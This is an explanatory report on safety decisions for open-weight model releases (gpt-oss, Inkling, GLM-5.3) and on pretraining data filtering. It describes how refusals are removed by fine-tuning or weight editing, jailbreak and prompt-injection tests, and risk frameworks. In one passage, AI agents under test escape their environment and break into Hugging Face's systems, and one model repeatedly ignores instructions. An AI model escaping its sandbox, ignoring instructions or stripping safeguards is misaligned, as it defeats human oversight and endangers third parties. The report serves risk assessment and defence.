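| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 63% (strong expert), 80% (consensus of experts) | Between the two |
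| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus of experts) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below the experts |

On the long questions, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the experts. Refusals can therefore hide much of what a model is able to do.

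According to Wallace and colleagues, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. On professional-level challenges, the gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The altered model mostly failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

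An attacker could let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on his own computer, but a company would probably notice hundreds of failed attempts on its live network.

The safeguards in the weights contributed little to these reassuring results. The released gpt-oss never refused anything in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. OpenAI had also roughly halved several sets of biology training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable closed model trained without that cut. OpenAI's case for release therefore depended mainly on the model's limited abilities.

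### Outside reviewers and an unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. Some of the resulting changes affected the evidence. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, then retested all the models.

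The reviewers could raise only limited objections. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days (METR, 2025). It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had METR delete from its post a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, though METR says that OpenAI's review of the post did not change its conclusions.

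METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. METR asked which scores would put a model in that category, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

This matters because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, but later fell short of them on TroubleshootingBench. The claim that gpt-oss is below High therefore depends heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. TroubleshootingBench compared models with experts on only 52 questions, so if a model answers a third of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Without the threshold, an outsider can't tell how far below it gpt-oss scored.

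### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

Inkling is much larger, with 975 billion weights. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even a compressed version needs at least 600 GB of memory on graphics processors, so hardly anyone could run it at home. Other companies also offer it as a hosted service. Thinking Machines was selling a model that businesses could customise, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported, and did not present it as the strongest available.

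Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision to release Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, such as weapons and hacking, and many other kinds of misuse. They also included harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless prompts that looked similar. Inkling performed about as well as other open-weight models.

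Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

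Thinking Machines says that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, where relevant, meaningfully weaker safeguards.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, writing that for an open-weight release, refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". The altered versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already gave, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

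Inkling's refusals were fairly good for an open-weight model. On FORTRESS, a test that includes disguised harmful requests, it scored 78.0%, the highest of the six open-weight models in the model card. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. A company choosing a model for its customers might care about this difference, but it hardly affects what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

The published evidence for Inkling is thinner than for gpt-oss. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and also trained the model to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, which could miss what a specialist might add through further training. It also gives no scores for the altered versions, so readers have to trust its summary. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI companies.

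### Marginal risk

Both decisions depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing it. If an open-weight model explains how to make a poison, for example, the relevant comparison is with what a poisoner could learn from a web search or a closed model. In symbols:

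marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly make this comparison. Many showed that a model could do something harmful but did not assess how much easier it made the harm. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

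The comparison shows why a wrapper guardrail hardly affects the decision to publish. If the model adds little danger with every safeguard removed, the developer doesn't need a filter to justify the release. A filter isn't enough to justify releasing a model that adds a lot of danger when unprotected, because the most dangerous users will delete the filter.

This reasoning is sound for planned attacks that could kill many people, where one capable attacker may be enough. It works less well for common harms involving people who never remove a safeguard. Testing whether Inkling can help a skilled attacker with a virus doesn't measure how it responds to a suicidal teenager. The relevant model for the teenager is the one with its refusals intact, and Handshake AI's tests covered that kind of conversation. Thinking Machines therefore relied on its safeguards to some extent, though not to stop attackers.

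In a middle case, a model adds moderate danger and most people who would misuse it lack the patience to remove its safeguards. Refusals and filters could then reduce the total harm, at least until someone shares a copy without them. A developer might reasonably count that delay in favour of releasing the model. But the weights remain available for years, and a safeguard that lasts a few weeks can't make up for much danger over that time.

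### Protections left to the deployer

Both developers still recommend wrapper guardrails to companies that build products on their models. OpenAI called its document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build and control the systems around gpt-oss. It advised some businesses to add safeguards like those on its own services. It also told developers to filter or summarise the model's written reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI had not trained that reasoning to follow its content rules.

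OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at following a standing instruction when a user's message contradicted it. A homework helper that relies on an instruction such as "never discuss gambling" would therefore get less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. Its developer could fine-tune gpt-oss to resist such messages or add a separate filter.

Thinking Machines warns that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly. It suggests adding filters such as Llama Guard, limits on how many requests a user can send, and monitoring. Llama Guard would help, but Waibl and colleagues found that other open-weight guards caught more.

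### Small additions can accumulate

Several releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose that 4% of novices could complete some dangerous task with existing models, and that each new release raises the share by 2 percentage points. If every developer accepts any increase of less than 3 points, all of them will publish. After ten releases, each within that limit, the share will be 24%.

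Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger as well as the increase. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem unless someone first sets a stable limit on tolerable risk. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 10% would have stopped the fourth release.

OpenAI had such a limit in its High threshold, so the objection applies less to the gpt-oss decision. But outsiders can't easily hold a company to a limit they can't see, especially if the company could revise it before the next release. The objection applies more to Thinking Machines, which primarily asked whether Inkling would add to the risk that open-weight models already posed. The company says it plans to publish a more detailed framework, including conditions under which it would stop.

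Open-weight models may need a stricter limit than closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for a different margin of safety because developers can do little to reduce the risk once the weights are public. It adds that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### The baseline rises with each release

The comparison also becomes easier to pass as other developers publish stronger models, as happened while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. OpenAI had been comparing it mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out. OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. The new models had lowered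 the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, though it was no less capable than before.

The baseline has since risen much further. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Across many kinds of tasks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. A developer that compares its model only with other open-weight models could therefore justify releasing a model with abilities that were new at the leading companies a few months earlier, as long as a less cautious developer had released them first.

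Withholding Inkling, however, would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from anyone who already had it. This is the best argument for considering marginal risk at all. If attackers can already get an equally useful model, withholding another protects few people.

But models with equal test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker, because one may be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at reading photographs of laboratory equipment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that similar test scores are only one input to a release decision, and that nobody has measured how many attackers would act only if a model were public and easy to use, or how much harm they would do. Thinking Machines accepted part of this argument. It said that matching existing models was not enough, and that it had also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility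 would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Developers can also use a released model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by existing open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. A comparison made on the day of release leaves out what developers later do with the model.

### An attacker may get more out of the model

A worst-case test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. OpenAI's result is more convincing than a small team's would be, because OpenAI had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have got the most out of the model. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, though other researchers had got better results by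 dividing work among several AI agents. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them. This strengthens its claim that gpt-oss added little beyond what existing models could do. It isn't evidence that gpt-oss stays below the High threshold, because an attacker who got more from gpt-oss than OpenAI did could bring it closer to that threshold, regardless of what rival models could do.

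METR identifies another route that the tests left out. A biology start-up with a bigger budget than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone with few resources could then download a model they could never have made. Like companies that weaken refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data, the start-up would intend no harm.

Attackers also have more time than OpenAI, which had to finish its tests before the release. They can return to the same weights whenever someone invents a better training method or better tools. Casper and colleagues note that a few training examples and more steps of reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. They add that researchers don't understand these hidden abilities well in open-weight models.

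Test questions can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A human uplift trial measures that usefulness more directly by comparing the performance of a group that has access to the model with that of a group that doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such trials as one of the three main ways to evaluate misuse, alongside automated tests and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines reported such a trial for these releases. Their evidence is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting how many people could carry out an attack.

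### Few developers test this way

Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI and Thinking Machines did more than most developers of open-weight models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. They proposed four approaches for open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found all four in only one family and none in most. Inkling came out too late to be included in the review.

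Casper and colleagues looked more narrowly at whether developers had tried harmful fine-tuning before release. Among the leading open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only one they knew of with published results. The others aren't necessarily dangerous, but an outsider who wants to know what they can do without refusals has to test them after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

The practice also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI spent time and computing power testing how dangerous gpt-oss could become, then published results that critics could use against the release. A developer that runs no such test has no awkward results to report, but its model still becomes part of the baseline for everyone else.

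Developers with less money can do some worst-case testing. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, tests versions with the refusals edited out alongside the normal ones, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The tests cover weapons, hacking, disinformation and child sexual abuse, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The head of safety and security then recommends for or against release.

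The Apertus team also gives early access to a private security company, the Swiss defence department's cyber campus and Spiez Laboratory, which is part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection. The laboratory tests whether the model helps with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small developer is unlikely to have such specialists on staff. If they find something dangerous before publication, the developer can still withhold the weights.

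## GLM-5.3: controls that lasted until the weights were published

A developer can also release a model in stages, for example to selected partners first, then to customers of a hosted service, and finally to everyone as a download. Until that last stage, the developer can see how people use the model and tighten the safeguards or cancel the release. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, tried a staged release in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model that was unusually good at hacking.

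### Eleven days in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had made it by further training the same base model it used for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected partners would get the model, and only users whose identity Z.ai had verified would be able to use the most sensitive hacking functions.

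Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of its weights.

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay therefore lasted 11 days, though some accounts round it up to two weeks. By 2 September, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash.

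*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that copies of GLM-5.3 without the refusals were online within days of the release. The date of the first copy is unclear, but any refusals Z.ai added during the delay may not have lasted much longer than the delay.

### What ended with the download

During those 11 days, anyone who wanted to use GLM-5.3 to break into the clinic's network would have needed access through Z.ai or one of its partners. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening could block a single suspicious request, and monitoring could also catch an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Because Z.ai controlled access, it could then cut the attacker off.

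Refusal training was the only control included in the download. Z.ai can still screen and monitor requests on its own service, but an attacker who can run the model elsewhere has no reason to use that service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged this when it announced the model. The restriction on sensitive functions did not apply to the published weights either, since Anthropic later found strong hacking abilities in them.

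One control survived in the licence. A company that hosts the full model for others must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which have the most to lose from hosting criminals, but leaves out small hosts that may check customers less. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard licence without this condition.

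The model's size is a more practical obstacle. The full version has 753 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware, so the student can't run it on her laptop. Many people will use it through a hosting company, which can restore filters and account bans. But an attacker can look for a host without those controls, or rent the hardware himself.

### Tests of the predecessor

How much Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights depends on what the model could do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested GLM-5.2 in July by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

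One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which asked for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Training a model to refuse such requests is difficult because a defender checking a flaw needs the same code as an attacker. CAISI noted that these results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

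GLM-5.2 did better at resisting prompt injection. None of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, got it to carry out an attacker's task. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, though not as long as closed American models. This safeguard is also in the weights, but the law firm whose agent reads contracts from the other side would want to keep it. CAISI tested only the original model, so the firm can't assume that a stripped copy is as resistant.

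AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute's study from July, is the source of the estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The two ends of that range come from different tests:

- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.
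- In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on a smaller set of tests. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so a well-defended company might be harder to attack. Price may matter to attackers as much as the lag does. One run through the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

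Safeguards barely affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Much of the answer soon came from GLM-5.3.

### Different scores for the same model

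At least three organisations ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got very different results. Vonk gives the figures from CAISI's 17 September assessment and Anthropic's 29 September assessment.

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit, pooled over three rounds | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best US result) |
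| Anthropic | Complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Anthropic's score is the lowest because an attack that only gets most of the way gets no credit. Anthropic's result also makes GLM-5.3 look closest to the closed models, because Anthropic compared it with an older one. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good on this test as the best closed model of April, but well behind the best one of September. That fits CAISI's overall estimate that it lags by about four months.

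Anthropic's other test had 100 tasks based on open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic treated this as the crossing of a threshold. A difference between zero and four in 100 would be thin evidence alone, but other testers also found a large improvement over GLM-5.2:

- Z.ai's own figures on a set of 869 attack-building tasks rose from 29 to 105 under the shorter of two time limits.
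- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

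In July, the American and British institutes had found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, which is running code of the attacker's choice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests. But only two months later, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in Anthropic's tests, so results for one open-weight model don't reliably predict results for the next.

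Anthropic's researchers also used the model as an attacker might. One of them set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These results show that an attack may now take little of an expert's time, but it's unclear how far a novice would get, since the researchers knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result.

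### The price of removing the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

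That comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the refusal training than it seems. Vonk notes that customers can't try two of the three techniques on Claude through Anthropic's service because they lack the necessary access. Claude is safer here largely because Anthropic controls access to it, an advantage Z.ai also had until 25 August.

The most effective technique was to edit the weights, which cut the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. It estimated that an experienced team could do it in about 600 hours for $1,200.

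This is much more than the tens of dollars that can be enough for a smaller model, but still cheap for a criminal group that expects to profit from break-ins. It may deter a curious teenager, but only until someone else pays and shares the result, as people did within days.

Anthropic and Z.ai describe the release differently. Fasano and colleagues write that it came "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent the delay strengthening them. Vonk points out that both can be true if the safeguards existed but were easy to remove. He also notes that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But the weights are public, so anyone with a few thousand dollars can check the removal cost without relying on Anthropic's good faith.

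### Four kinds of actor and three release zones

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out how a developer should decide whether to release a model's weights. It starts by distinguishing four kinds of actor who could use the weights.

| Actor | What they can do with downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing tools and try published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
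| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, data and computing power like the developer's own |

A hosted service can admit some of these people and turn others away, but all of them can download published weights. Ordinary users can also run copies from which a professional team has removed the guardrails. A developer who considers only the changes ordinary users could make themselves will therefore underestimate what those users end up with.

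Z.ai and Concordia AI then sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original model and for versions that others might modify, including stripped ones.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer considers whether to publish.
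- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to belong there after publication, nobody can recall it, and other organisations have to limit the damage.

The condition on the green zone is the most important part, because it rules out counting on refusals that someone will remove. OpenAI and Thinking Machines applied essentially the same test to their models. The condition is hard to reconcile with the release of GLM-5.3. The framework presents that release as a good example of staging, but doesn't give the model's zone or any results for a version without refusals. If GLM-5.3 was in the yellow zone on 14 August, something should have lowered the risk of a stripped copy before 25 August. Stronger refusals would have been stripped too, so the reduction would have had to come from something like repairs to vulnerable software, and 11 days is a short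 time for those.

The framework also covers wrapper guardrails. Z.ai and Concordia AI write that anyone with the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" an added guard model, but that guard models still help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated people. They take this from the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post, so it isn't independent evidence, but it matters that a leading developer of open-weight models accepts both points.

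For GLM-5.3, the claim about accidents is stronger than the claim about unsophisticated people. Irregular found in separate tests that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. If the law firm had it manage files, a check that blocked unexpected deletions would protect the firm from its own agent, and nobody there would want to remove it. Few unsophisticated people can run a model this large themselves, so the claim about them depends on whether hosting companies install a guard model.

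### What a short delay gives defenders

A delay helps defenders if they use it to repair software before attackers get the model. Suppose GLM-5.3 can find a flaw in the clinic's appointment system. Defenders need nine days after they get the model to find the flaw and publish a fix. The clinic installs updates once a month, so on average it will install the fix 15 days after it comes out.

| Defenders' head start | Average time the clinic is exposed |
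|---|---|
| None | 24 days |
| 11 days | About 13 days |
| Four months | None |

In this invented case, an 11-day delay nearly halves the exposure. But this holds only if someone with early access examines the clinic's appointment system, and Z.ai gave the model to a small group of partners who were more likely to look at widely used software. The delay also doesn't help with flaws that defenders overlook and attackers find months later.

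Closed models had already given defenders a longer head start. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had a head start of about four months by the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and Z.ai's delay added 11 days to that. For the software those organisations checked, the lag between closed and open-weight models probably mattered more than the staged release.

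A longer delay could also have helped Z.ai decide whether to publish the weights. CAISI published its assessment 23 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its analysis 35 days after. If Z.ai had given outside testers the model on 14 August and waited for their findings, it could have considered measurements of the model's hacking ability and the cost of removing its guardrails while it could still decide not to publish. Z.ai would have lost some of its commercial lead by waiting five or six weeks, but it could have recovered that lead, whereas it cannot undo publication.

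### Defenders who need an open model

Withholding a model like GLM-5.3 would also hurt defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after American models' guardrails stopped them from helping, Axios reported. An investigator who asks a model to explain attack code can look just like an attacker, and a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait weeks for approval as a trusted user.

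This is only one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem is general. Refusals that protect the clinic from a stranger can also keep the clinic's own security staff from finding out what the stranger did. The staff may also prefer a model on their own servers to avoid sending evidence of a breach to another company. They wouldn't necessarily need a copy with the guardrails removed, since GLM-5.2 as released didn't refuse any of CAISI's attack-building tasks.

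Z.ai argues that powerful defensive tools should be available to small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software, most of whom would not be admitted to a programme like Anthropic's. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, and that over 1,000 of them are of critical or high severity. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. However, a flaw that Z.ai has found remains just as dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. A volunteer who receives 50 reports in a week may not get through them before an attacker with the same model finds one of the flaws.

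Supporters of open models also have reasons unrelated to hacking. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest is preventing concentrated power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Someone who accepts that argument might tolerate some additional attacks, but the clinic would suffer part of the harm without having had any say.

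### Attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers were already using open tools before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

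The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that this model or missing guardrails caused the rise. Other capable open-weight models were available, and an attacker may choose one because it is cheap and never have a request refused. The attackers who bought resold access may have been using hosted models, whose safeguards the host could still enforce. To attribute attacks to removed guardrails, investigators would need to know which model an attacker used, whether its guardrails had been removed, and whether the original would have refused the attacker's requests.

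The centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. For the clinic, that means installing updates weekly instead of monthly. In the appointment system example, this would cut the average wait for a fix from 15 days to between three and four. With an 11-day head start, the clinic would be exposed for less than two days on average, whether or not the attacker's copy of GLM-5.3 still had its refusals.

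## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A copy of GLM-5.3 without its refusals is dangerous because its weights still contain the knowledge needed to write attacks. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing documents about it before training. Someone who then deletes every filter and refusal still can't get that knowledge from the model.

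Stability AI and OpenAI both cleaned their training data with this aim, but neither published a measure of how much work it would take to restore the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured this for knowledge related to biological weapons.

### How the filter worked

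The researchers started with about 410 million web documents and filtered them in three steps:

1. A language model read some 15,000 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats and picked out their specialist terms. After a second check, 6,178 terms went on a blocklist.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
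3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those that seemed to concern biological threats.

In tests, the blocklist alone found 98% of the relevant documents, but up to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier was meant to identify those so they could stay in the training data. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% of the computing power used to train one model.

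The filter is cheap only for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. It can't remove anything from a finished model such as GLM-5.3, so O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained each model, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific text. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in the knowledge they contained came from the filter.

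The researchers trained one model on all the data. For another, they used what they called the strong filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document with two blocked terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter worked the same way for most of the training, but in the final stage it used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that showed no options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

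| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Without options to choose from, the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject. The result is less clear on the multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. The weak filter halved the model's lead over guessing, from 18 points to 9, and it is hard to tell how much of the remaining lead comes from knowledge and how much from test-taking skill. Unrelated abilities hardly changed.

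However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. A more capable model might infer more of the missing biology from the remaining documents.

Anthropic ran a similar filtering experiment with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that the model's score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, erasing a third of its lead over guessing. Its general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. But the classifier that had done best in earlier tests on AI-written documents was no help on real ones. When the researchers added it as a second filtering step, the model's weapons score rose slightly.

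### Training the knowledge back in

The more important test for an open-weight model is whether somebody can restore what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered model had before any fine-tuning, according to EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*.

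For comparison, the researchers applied a defence called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal calculations go wrong on a dangerous subject. A small amount of fine-tuning restored the model's full score. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training.

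Circuit breaking also stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from that text. An honest deployer who trains the homework helper on school exercises could weaken its refusals, but wouldn't teach it virology that it had never learned.

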